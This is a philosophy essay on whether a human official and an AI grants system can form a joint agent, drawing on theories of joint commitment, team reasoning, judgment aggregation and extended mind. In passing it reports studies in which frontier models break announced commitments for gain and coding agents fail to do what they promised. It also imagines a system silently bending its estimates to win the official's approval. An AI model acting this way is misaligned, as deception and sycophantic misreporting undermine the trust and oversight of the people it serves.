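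The power to retrain a system raises a different problem. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A developer could rewrite such a document and retrain the system so that it no longer honours an earlier agreement. This alone doesn't show that the agreement never bound it. If someone brainwashes a man into forgetting his promise, he has still made it, and the brainwasher has no authority to release him. Likewise, if the retrained system is still the same system, the official could say that its commitment stands and that it has stopped keeping it. The problem is worse if she can retrain the system herself, because she then controls both sides of the agreement, and the rule that neither party can cancel it alone gives no protection.

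A system being switched off is more like a person falling ill. Gilbert accepts that someone who can't go on may say so without asking permission. But a party that may not exist on Friday can't give much assurance about what it will do then. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines this problem in language-model agents, which may promise things they have no means of doing, or things they could do only if they were still running later.

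### A functional substitute for obligation

People who work with a robot may not need it to have real obligations to them, as long as it behaves as though it did. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) distinguish two functions of commitments. Commitments reduce uncertainty about whether a partner is motivated, how the partner plans to proceed, and whether both sides know these things. They also create expectations about what a partner should do. If a friend who always orders beer orders water, you are surprised, but if she fails to give up her seat to an elderly passenger, you may feel entitled to criticize her.

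The researchers' example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham dealt with commitments mainly at the start of a tour. The researchers proposed, but had not yet built, a guide that would manage them throughout. It would tell the visitor to follow and check that she did. If she wandered off, it would stop, look back and wait, then approach and ask whether everything was all right. If it went too fast and she called "Wait for me!", it would apologize and slow down.

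A substitute of this kind could give people much of the stability that Gilbert wants, but only if it also handled release correctly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in chats with several participants. Smaller models went on keeping promises after the person they had made them to had released them. Larger models and those that reason at length dropped promises on anyone's direct word. Nearly all of them obeyed when a bystander told them to reinstate a promise. The paper concludes that an agent can get this right if it has the rule about who may release a promise and keeps a ledger of which promises stand. (A joint commitment would need a stricter rule, since both parties must agree to end it.)

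Models also break commitments that nobody has released them from. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old models, each added a feature to the same software. The pairs succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent adding both features, partly because the agents did not do what they had told each other they would. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which a model publicly announces a move and can then privately make a different one. It found that frontier models readily break their word for gain.

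Better engineering could fix all of this without answering Gilbert's question. The grants system can use a ledger to track which promises to keep, but the ledger doesn't give the official and the system rights against each other. The official can plan the week's work without those rights, but she and the system can't form a plural subject in Gilbert's sense without them.

### The I-mode and the we-mode

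Tuomela's theory starts from how group members reason. Someone who acts in the *I-mode* reasons from her own beliefs and goals. She may have adopted the group's goal as one of her own, which Tuomela calls the *pro-group I-mode*. Someone who acts in the *we-mode* treats the group's goal as her reason for acting, is committed to the other members as well as to herself, and takes the goal to be met for every member if it is met for any. Two builders stacking bricks might do the same thing in different modes. The one in the pro-group I-mode thinks, "I want to help with the tower, so I'll place my brick," while the one in the we-mode thinks, "We are building a tower, and that takes all our bricks, so I'll place mine."

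The difference matters when each person's best move depends on what the other does. Suppose a flood hits two districts, High and Low, and cuts the grants office's network, so the official and the system can't contact each other. Emergency money can go out to a district today only if the official visits it and the system clears its paperwork. Helping High is worth 10 to each of them, and helping Low is worth 1. If they choose different districts, they achieve nothing.

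| | System chooses High | System chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Official chooses High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Official chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. High looks like the obvious choice, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Under that theory, each player should choose the best reply to what the other will do. If the system chooses High, the official gets 10 from High and 0 from Low, so she should choose High. If it chooses Low, she gets 0 from High and 1 from Low, so she should choose Low. The same reasoning applies to the system. Both High-High and Low-Low are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by switching alone.

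To choose between them, the official needs to know the probability *p* that the system will choose High. High is worth 10*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better whenever *p* is more than 1/11. That threshold is low, but she can't show by best-reply reasoning that *p* exceeds it, because what the system does depends on what it expects her to do, which depends on what she expects of it. If she assumes that the system picks at random, High is worth 5 and Low 0.5, but she then reaches the right answer only by assuming that her partner isn't reasoning at all.

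Wanting the best for the group, as in the pro-group I-mode, doesn't help either, because the official and the system already have identical payoffs. A team reasoner instead compares the four combinations, sees that High-High is best for the two of them, and does her part in it. She doesn't have to predict the system's choice first, but she does need some reason to think that it will reason as part of the team too, because choosing High achieves nothing if the system chooses Low.

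Some models already do well in games like this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other once, without communicating, and told each copy only that the other player was running the same model. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models did well when the players had to match but came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose differently. These results aren't clear evidence of team reasoning, because a copy can settle on High by reasoning that its twin will make the same choice it does, without considering what "we" should do. The official is not a copy of the grants system, so neither can reason this way about the other.

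Team reasoning also doesn't help when two options are equally good. People often solve such problems by picking whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the models favoured central options. The models' performance rose to the human level or above when they were asked to choose what was most culturally relevant to humans. A person and a machine may therefore need to agree in advance on how to break ties.

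### Planning in the we-mode

The philosopher Raul Hakli has proposed building team reasoning into robots and extending it from single choices to whole plans. In Bratman's account, each agent starts with its own plan and adjusts it until the plans mesh. In Hakli's proposal, the human and the robot instead first settle what makes a plan good, then find the best plan for the pair, and each work out their own part from it. They then carry out their parts while watching each other, and replan or help if something goes wrong.

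In Hakli's example, a human and a robot are building a tower, and both would rather the other did the lifting. If each reasons selfishly, both wait and nothing gets built. If they instead rank plans by total effort, the best plan is for whoever is nearer to a brick to pick it up. When the human is nearer, the robot waits. If she does something else, the robot looks for the best plan that fits what she has already done. In a search for a missing person, if a robot expects its partner to emerge from behind an obstacle and doesn't see her, it can infer that something has gone wrong and go to check.

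This method has three requirements. The human and the robot need a shared goal, and must put aside private goals that conflict with it. They need a shared way of evaluating plans, and if they plan separately, they must search the same range of plans or they may settle on different ones. Each must also be able to see enough of the other's actions to notice when the plan has failed. Hakli presents the method as a sketch that still needs testing. The method rests partly on the conjecture that people use team reasoning and would find a robot that did the same easier to predict.

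All three are a problem in the grants office. The official and the system may not share a goal, they never settled on a standard for judging projects, and she can't observe most of the system's work. Hakli also suggests that when a human departs from the plan the robot predicted, the robot should adjust its evaluation function to predict them better next time. That would help with building towers, but in the grants office the same kind of adjustment turned the official's habits into the standard by which the system judges applications.

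### Cohen and Levesque's teams

Computer scientists were working on a similar problem decades earlier. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, A and B. A leads B home until B recognizes the way. Suppose each intends only to do his part for as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing stops him from speeding off. Even if A does know the way, he may drive on when B pulls over with engine trouble, mistakenly concluding that B now knows it too.

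The researchers first tried to treat the pair as a single agent. A single agent is committed to a goal if it believes that the goal is not yet achieved, wants to achieve it, and keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal is achieved, is impossible, or no longer serves its purpose. For the pair, they replaced "believes" with "mutually believes". This failed because the members can learn different things. If A alone discovers that the goal is impossible, A must give it up, even though the pair does not yet mutually believe that it is impossible.

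Their solution was to require less of each member while the joint commitment lasts. At any time, one of these must be true of A, and likewise of B:

- A still has the goal.
- A believes that the goal is achieved, and wants to make this mutually believed.
- A believes that the goal is impossible, and wants to make this mutually believed.

A driver who gives up on the convoy therefore still has to tell the other driver. The researchers derived this formally, so a designer doesn't need a separate rule about communication. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* adapted the theory for teams of software agents, so that members would not waste time or take risks for a goal that a teammate knew was over.

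Unlike in Gilbert's theory, a driver who finds that the goal is impossible has to inform his partner but doesn't need his partner's permission to stop. The commitment is a lasting goal in each driver's mind, which is much easier to build into a machine than a debt. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, observe that a convoy seems to act like a single agent with its own beliefs and goals, but they hold that beliefs and goals ultimately belong to the individuals. The failed first definition shows one reason for caution about the single-agent description. A person acting alone can simply drop a plan when she learns it won't work, but a team member who learns this also has to tell the others.

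### Does reasoning as one agent make one agent?

The official could ask "What should we do?" every morning even if the system never did anything similar. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, points out that leading accounts of team reasoning contain no group agent, only individuals who each reason as if they were parts of one. People do not create a group agent merely by thinking of themselves as parts of one.

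Blomberg adds that such thinking doesn't even guarantee cooperation. Suppose Jane and Hilda have agreed to hike up a mountain as one, and Jane picks Hilda up and carries her, struggling, to the top. They have imitated a single hiker fairly well, but they haven't cooperated. A single agent can have parts that fight each other, like a state whose dictator lets ministers battle to the death over policy. Blomberg therefore proposes that the participants act as if they were parts of a properly functioning body, whose parts do not force one another along. That may explain cooperation, but the body is still only imagined.

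The best reply is that the thought alone creates nothing, but a group whose members all reason this way reliably can function as an agent. In Tuomela's theory, members construct the group's goals together and then act on them. If the official and the system agreed on a standard for judging projects, derived their own tasks from it, noticed when the plan was failing and revised it together, the pair would meet the functional conditions for being an agent. The members' habit of asking what "we" should do would help the pair meet those conditions.

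This reply works only if the standard guides the pair even when one of them would rather depart from it. The standard should also lead the official and the system to correct each other. If it is only the official's taste, which the system has learned to copy, then asking "What should we do?" will always produce the answer she would have given alone.

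## Group judgments that no member holds

Some groups reach verdicts that few or none of their members share, through reasoning that looks sound. Legal scholars noticed this in courts in the 1980s. List and Pettit proved a general theorem about it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), and Pettit has since used such cases to argue that some groups have minds of their own. Nobody would need to credit the grants official and the system with judgments of their own as a pair if they always reached the verdict she would have reached alone, but the two of them can produce a case of this kind.

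### Three judges and a contract

A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
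| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. If the court adopted the majority view in every column, it would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because the majorities consist of different judges. Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 believe there was a breach, and only judge 3 believes both.

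Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that bases a decision on several connected questions. They imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition has majority support even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

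### What the theorem rules out

Majority voting is only one rule for judgment aggregation, which means turning the members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into judgments of the group. List and Pettit wanted to know whether a better rule would avoid the problem. They consider any group of two or more members that has to judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They want the group's judgments to be:

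- *complete*: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation;
- *consistent*: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation;
- *deductively closed*: the group accepts everything on the agenda that follows logically from what it accepts.

They also set three conditions on the rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
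- *Anonymity*: if the members swapped their sets of judgments among themselves, the result would be the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem states that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

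The court example shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must treat any two propositions with equally many supporters alike. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure also commits it to "there was both a contract and a breach", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "there was both a contract and a breach", which implies that there was a contract, a proposition it did not accept. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a rule that requires unanimity or one that always sides with the minority.

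For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the numbers equal. In even-numbered groups, a tie is enough. If the official's answer on funding a project is "yes" and the system's is "no", each answer has one vote, so the rule must accept both answers or neither. The office could refuse whenever there is doubt, but that would favour "no" over "yes" and so breach systematicity.

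The theorem doesn't show how often a group will reach inconsistent judgments. Majority voting may work for years before the members happen to disagree in a way that produces an inconsistency.

### Ways round the theorem

Groups can still reach consistent judgments if they give up one of the requirements. Under a *premise-based* procedure, the court votes on the contract and the breach and derives its verdict from those two answers. It finds the defendant liable, against the opinion of two of its three judges. This violates systematicity, because the votes on liability no longer count. The members also have to agree on which questions are the premises, and they may not. An official who is certain that a project is a waste of money might start from that judgment and conclude that something must be wrong with the applicant.

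Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the court votes only on liability and finds the defendant not liable. It avoids contradiction by taking no collective view on the contract or the breach, so its judgments are incomplete and it can't give reasons as a court. Similarly, in 1949 five of the nine US Supreme Court justices agreed on a result for two different reasons, each of which a majority of the court rejected. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". A grants office that used a conclusion-based procedure would have the same problem if it had to explain its refusals.

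A *sequential* procedure takes the questions one at a time and lets earlier answers bind later ones. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party can afford either of the first two policies without cutting other spending, but not both, and its members split in the same pattern as the judges. If the earlier votes bind the party, it has to cut other spending, although most members oppose this. If it had voted on other spending first, it would have protected that spending and could then have adopted only whichever of the other two policies came up next. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome.

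A group can also keep its answers consistent by requiring more than a simple majority. For *k* questions, it can accept only answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject any given answer, so at least one member must accept all of them. That member is consistent, so the group's answers are too. With three questions the threshold is more than two-thirds, so three judges would have to be unanimous. A group of two would always have to be unanimous. Under this rule, however, a group would often have no view.

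The problem disappears if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. Majority voting then always gives the judgments of the person in the middle, so the group is consistent, but only because it has the same judgments as one of its members. In the grants office, the system's rankings have come to match the official's taste, so the office has become less likely to reach a verdict she doesn't share.

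Since AI systems often produce probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, a mixed group could average them, but the dilemma can return when the group has to act. If the three judges were all certain of their answers, averaging would give a probability of 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for both, which is coherent. But if the court treats anything above one half as a "yes", it will again find that there was a contract and that there was a breach, but not that there were both.

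The remaining option is to give up anonymity. If one person's judgments always count as the group's, the group will be as consistent as that person. A group can also give different members authority over different questions, which makes sense when a person and a machine are good at different things.

### A grant that both members would refuse

Suppose that the grants office funds a project if and only if the applicant is competent (*p*) and the project is needed (*q*). The official meets the applicants, so the office lets her settle *p*. The AI system can compare conditions in every district, so the office lets it settle *q*. For one application, their judgments are:

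| | Competent (*p*)? | Needed (*q*)? | Fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Team | Yes (official decides) | Yes (system decides) | Yes |

The team funds a project that each member would refuse if deciding alone. Anonymity fails because the result depends on who holds which view. If the two members swapped their judgments, the team would reject both *p* and *q*. Systematicity also fails, because the team rejects *p* when both members reject it but accepts funding even though both reject it.

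The decision may still be a good one. Suppose that half of all applicants are competent and half of all projects are needed, independently of each other. Each member is right 90% of the time on its own question and 60% of the time on the other's, and their errors are independent. The official's "yes" on competence makes the odds 9 to 1 that the applicant is competent, and the system's less reliable "no" reduces them to 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. The same calculation gives 6/7 for need, so the chance that the project meets both conditions is 36/49, or about 73%. If the office had assigned the questions the wrong way round, so that each member was right 90% of the time on the other's question and 60% of the time on its own, the same answers would give only 1/49, or about 2%. The quality of the team's verdict therefore depends on whether someone has checked which member is better at each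 question.

If the official did this calculation, she might change her mind and support the grant. The team would then no longer hold a judgment that she rejects. The team's judgment continues to differ from its members' judgments only while the members keep their own opinions and let the procedure overrule them.

Funding one project that both members oppose doesn't make the pair an agent. Two consultants who had never met could each fill in one column of a form, and a clerk could send out the money whenever both answers were "yes". They too would sometimes fund projects that both of them opposed. The members' answers and the rule fully explain the result, and nothing so far shows that the pair has goals it would pursue by other means if circumstances changed. A group can also be an agent without making decisions its members oppose, since the members of a well-run company could agree with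 everything it decides.

### Noticing and repairing contradictions

Pettit relies on what a group does over a longer period. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says a group has beliefs and goals of its own if it generally forms and gives up its representations in line with its evidence, and acts in line with those representations and its goals. Its earlier judgments must constrain its later ones, so the group has to notice and address conflicts among them. This may be why Pettit lists constructing a voice for the group separately from authorizing one, since members can quickly authorize a voting rule but someone must still resolve any contradictions it produces.

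Suppose that the official must sign every payment, and that she withholds her signature when the team is about to fund a project she considers useless. The office has now recorded that the applicant is competent, that the project is needed, that the office funds all such projects, and that it isn't funding this one. A pair of members who merely pass answers to each other might leave this contradiction unresolved. A team that could pass Pettit's test would resolve it in one of several ways. It could pay the grant after all. It could reopen the question of need and show the system whatever the official has seen, or reopen the question of competence. Or it could change its rule, perhaps by adding a condition about cost, and apply the new rule to the next applicant as well.

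To do this reliably, a human-AI team would need a record of its past judgments and the reasons for them, which both members could consult and which would remain when one of them was replaced. The team would also need to search that record for conflicts. An AI system is well suited to this because it can compare a new application with thousands of old ones. It might report that the office turned down a similar clinic in March because the district already had two. Either member would need to be able to reopen an old question. The team would also need a settled way of deciding which of several conflicting judgments to give up, because logic shows only that it can't consistently keep them all.

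That last task is the one most likely to fall to a single member. If the official always decides which judgment to drop, the office's consistency is just hers. If the system adjusts its estimate of need without saying so whenever she shows disapproval of a project, no contradiction will appear in the record, but only because the system has stopped exercising the authority the office gave it. A system that aims at her approval has a reason to do this. The evidence of a group view would be better if the record led the official to revise her opinion in March and the system to revise its own in June, for reasons that each could check.

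The office may also change its mind. If a project was unnecessary last year but a flood has since made it necessary, the two verdicts don't conflict. A checking routine that flagged every difference would make it harder for the team to revise its judgments when it has good reason to.

### How members' judgments fix the group's

If a team can hold a judgment that neither member holds, one might suspect that something mysterious has been added to them. List and Pettit deny this. They hold that a group's attitudes *supervene* on the contributions of its members, which means that the group's attitudes can't differ unless something in those contributions differs too. (This assumes that the group's procedures stay the same.)

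A simpler kind of dependence fails, in which the group's judgment on each question depends only on the members' judgments on that same question. In the grant that both members would refuse, the official accepts only *p*, the system accepts only *q*, and the team pays. With another application, the official might accept only *q* and the system only *p*. Because the official decides *p* and the system decides *q*, the team then rejects both and refuses the grant. Each member opposes funding in both cases, so the team's decision can't be determined from their views on funding, but it can be from their views on *p* and *q* taken together. The dependence is holistic, in that the group's whole set of judgments depends on the members' whole sets of judgments.

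A team's views can depend on its past decisions as well as its members' current opinions. Two offices whose members have identical opinions today might hold different views as offices, because one decided a question last year that the other never faced. The "contributions" on which a team's views depend therefore have to include what members contributed in the past.

The facts that determine the office's judgment also include the AI system's contributions. List points out that an AI system's attitudes do not supervene on human attitudes. Its designers and operators influence it causally, much as parents influence a child, but two systems could judge differently even if the people around them thought exactly the same things. So even a complete account of the official's beliefs would leave open whether the office will fund a project. This doesn't show that the system is a member in any rich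 sense, since a thermometer's reading would also be among those facts if it settled whether the office paid for winter heating.

### Groups and machines as two kinds of agent

According to List, group agents such as companies and advanced AI systems are both goal-directed agents other than individual human beings, and both can make a large difference to the world. Both also combine inputs from many sources, need to be rational as a whole to function well, and have to update their beliefs. List even calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, whose hardware is social instead of electronic. This parallel could easily be mistaken for an argument that the official and the system form one agent.

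This comparison between two kinds of agent leaves open whether members of different kinds can form a single agent together. A cat and a company may both be agents, but we wouldn't conclude from this that a company and its office cat together form another agent. List mentions drones with remote human pilots but sets them aside.

The parallel removes one obstacle, since it would be odd if biological, electronic and social hardware could each support agency but a mixture of them could not. List expects new technologies to blur the boundaries between the three. But whether a particular mixture is an agent depends on how it works. List's test is whether we need a group agent to explain what the group does, as physicists need electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena. To apply this test to the grants office, we would look at how it responds to contradictions over several years rather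 than at a single surprising grant.

List also separates being an agent from being easy to interpret as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats such success only as evidence that the system really has states that represent the world and encode goals. On List's view, an auditor who finds it convenient to talk about what "the office" wants would still have to ask where those states are. They might be in the record, the scoring rules or the official's memory.

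### The individualist reply

Individualists accept that people organize themselves into courts and companies but deny that this creates any additional agents. Ludwig reads plural sentences as reports of one event with several agents, and this reading easily accounts for the two-member grant. The official settled one question, the system settled another, and the money was paid as a result. This explanation doesn't require the group to be a third agent that believed the clinic deserved the money.

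The individualist reading is harder to apply to a sentence such as "the office has held since March that the district needs clinics". That sentence could still be true in December, after a new official has arrived and the developer has replaced the system, even if no current member has ever considered the question. An individualist can plausibly say that the newcomers have agreed to treat old decisions as binding, but this explanation has to include roles, records and procedures as well as individuals. The more of these it includes, the closer it comes to describing what Pettit calls a group agent.

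Another objection to the group-mind hypothesis is that members' own aims may explain why a group stays consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three colleagues at a Chicago airport who will take the train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on a different count, but majorities approve it on all three, so they board a train that none of them would have chosen. If they do this because each wants the group to be consistent, their individual aims explain the group's behaviour, and there is no need to suppose that the group has a mind. The entry adds that this explanation makes strong assumptions about how groups maintain their rationality. Those assumptions might be false in a human-AI team. A checking routine that a contractor wrote years ago could keep the records consistent while the official signs what it passes and the system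 responds only to its scores. Neither member would then be aiming at consistency for the pair. But the objector could point to the routine instead, and explaining the pair's consistency by software is no better for the group-mind hypothesis than explaining it by people's intentions.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit draw an invalid inference. Their premises are that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its beliefs depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. They conclude that facts about groups do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that one can't predict a group's beliefs from facts about its members. The two-member grant case supports the paper's objection, at least for small groups with clear rules, because anyone who knows the rule and the members' answers on *p* and *q* can predict the team's decision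 with certainty. Prediction becomes difficult only when the procedures are informal or the history is long, and the difficulty then comes from complexity. One can accept this and still believe in group agents, if one thinks an agent can be real even when its states reduce to those of its parts.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) rejects the idea of group agents altogether. Spiegel prefers the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of human cooperation, in which early humans had to hunt together or starve, and learned to coordinate with partners on a shared goal. As groups grew, people came to rely on norms that everyone in the culture knew, which let strangers cooperate too. Spiegel says that at each stage there are only individuals who synchronize their intentions. On this view, a group's decision comes from combining what its members want in some way,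 and they must all share at least the wish to belong to the group.

From this point of view, List and Pettit's use of the impossibility theorem looks like a trick. When voting fails to yield a coherent group view, they say that the group must develop a mind of its own, although they could just as well say that it failed to form a view. Spiegel is right that the theorem doesn't prove that any group mind exists. It is a result about rules for combining judgments, and it would be true even if there were no courts. But courts regularly reach coherent decisions, by procedures that sometimes overrule most of the judges on the final question. List and Pettit need the theorem only to show that such coherence takes more than counting votes on each question. Whether the groups that achieve it are agents is a separate, empirical question.

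Spiegel also compares groups to gases. The laws of thermodynamics are a convenient summary that reduces to the statistics of particles, and talk of group agents may likewise be useful shorthand for what individuals do. But a gas does have a temperature, even though physicists can explain it in terms of particles, so the comparison can also be used to defend group agents. Spiegel would answthat a level of description can be useful without being a level of existence. The two sides disagree here about what it takes to exist, and no fact about the grants office will settle that. Evidence can, however, bear on how often explanations need group agents. Spiegel suggests that AI-assisted research could make it increasingly feasible to describe groups in terms of their individual members. If so, fewer explanations will need group agents, and List's provisional reason for believing in them will become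 weaker.

A team with an AI member is an awkward case for Spiegel's account. The grants system may have no wish to belong to anything, in which case only the official and her human colleagues synchronize, and they synchronize on using the system. The office is then again described as a person with an elaborate instrument. But in the two-member case the office acted on the judgment that the project was needed, which the official rejects. An individualist who denies that the system is an agent can't attribute that judgment to anybody. The best available answer is that nobody made it, and that the official had agreed in advance to be bound by a measurement, as a doctor might follow a test result against her own impression of the patient.

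## Thinking spread across people and machines

When the grants office acts on a judgment that the official rejects, an individualist has to find someone who made that judgment, and may find nobody. Researchers who study distributed cognition don't have to, because they hold that some cognitive processes, such as remembering or calculating, run across several people and artefacts and are best understood by studying the whole system. If they are right, the office could think in ways that neither the official nor the AI system does alone, though this wouldn't settle whether the office is an agent.

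### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner approaching a runway has to slow down without stalling, so its crew extends slats and flaps that enlarge the wings. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) examines how the crew keeps track of these speeds. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, had observed crews on more than 100 flights.

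About 25 to 30 minutes before an MD-80 lands, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with only the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The same pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places on the rim of an airspeed dial.

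Ten to fifteen minutes later, the plane begins to slow. When the needle nears the first bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. On the final approach, an orange bug inside the dial marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so a pilot can check whether the plane is within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the base. The engineers had not planned this use of the bug's width, which they chose so that the bug would be easy to find but never hide more than one large mark on the dial.

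Hutchins argues that speed bugs leave the pilots' memories unchanged, so he disagrees with the usual description of them as memory aids. The bugs let a pilot see whether a needle is close to a marker instead of having to recall a number, read the dial and compare the two. Both pilots could forget the number 227 as soon as they had set the bugs and still extend the slats on time, provided they remembered what each bug meant. Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers because the whole system creates a representation, keeps it, and later uses it to organize what the crew does.

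A complete theory of the pilots' own memories would not explain how the crew gets the speeds right, because it would leave out the card, the spoken numbers and the bugs. This is a reply to the objection that the pilots do the remembering and the cockpit merely helps. Hutchins concludes that systems larger than a person may have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of the people in them. The cockpit's memory may still reduce to the pilots, the cards and the dials taken together, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The paper's account of the procedure is deliberately stylized and includes no measurements of how often crews make mistakes. It makes a good case for studying the cockpit as a unit, but does not settle whether the cockpit is anything more than a unit of study.

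A researcher could study the grants office in the same way, by following a preference from the official's note to the system's scores, then to the ranking, and then to what she reads and writes next. In the cockpit, each speed card shows the weight it applies to and normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can notice if someone chose the wrong card. The official can't check the ranking this way, because it doesn't show which of her notes it is based on. The system's scores also change every time she writes something, whereas a speed card stays the same for the life of the plane.

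### Otto's notebook and an AI assistant

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask how far a single person's mind reaches. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but only about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it went on in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

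Clark and Chalmers also argue that beliefs can be stored partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook explains his walk just as her memory explains hers. If the notebook had listed 51st Street, he would have gone there, even with everything inside his head unchanged.

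The notebook has four features that make it a good candidate for part of Otto's mind:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted each entry in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and are unsure about the fourth.

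Suppose that the official has an AI assistant on her phone that keeps notes of their earlier conversations. If she consults it before every funding decision, it meets the first condition, at least for grants. The assistant is also easy to reach, and a short outage would matter no more than Otto being unable to read his notebook in the dark. But a notebook holds the same sentence until somebody changes it, whereas an assistant that composes each answer afresh may call an applicant reliable on Monday and doubtful on Tuesday. She then has no settled entry that she could have believed all along.

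One objection to the third condition is that careless users meet it best. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may accept what an AI system tells them without checking it, because it is fluent and sounds plausible. An official who does this comes closer to having an extended mind than one who checks every answer. The objection is not decisive, because people trust bad memories too, but it does mean that extending one's mind can make it worse.

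Notes that the official dictated herself meet the fourth condition. A conclusion that the assistant reached overnight doesn't, because she has never considered it. If we drop this condition, as Clark and Chalmers are tempted to, she might already believe whatever the assistant would tell her tomorrow, including things about applicants she has never heard of. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting, but such people are no longer unusual.

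Unlike a notebook, the assistant can reason as well as retrieve information. *The extended hollowed mind* calls this "integrative reasoning", which includes combining sources and evaluating arguments. In the Tetris sense, this reasoning could be part of the official's thinking while she works with the assistant, even though its conclusions are not her beliefs until she accepts them. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a term for work with generative AI, such as writing and drawing, that does not fit neatly under either intention or extension. For example, when a model finishes the official's sentence, she may have neither had those words in mind nor looked them up.

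### A language model with a notebook

After chatbots had become common, Clark returned to the subject in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), which describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. The researchers divided 58 of Clark's publications into 7,931 paragraphs and put these in a database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model with the question. The model, an old version of GPT, needs no further training. Since it seems to use the database much as Otto uses his notebook, the researchers asked whether it, too, was an extended system.

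They concluded that it wasn't, after considering two problems. The first is redundancy. With the database off and only its standard instructions, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. When the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it identified Otto correctly. It must have learned about him in training, whereas Otto presumably doesn't have the museum's address in his head. (The model did need the database to learn that Clark had a cat called Lolo.) The second problem is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy the app starts every search and the model passively receives the results.

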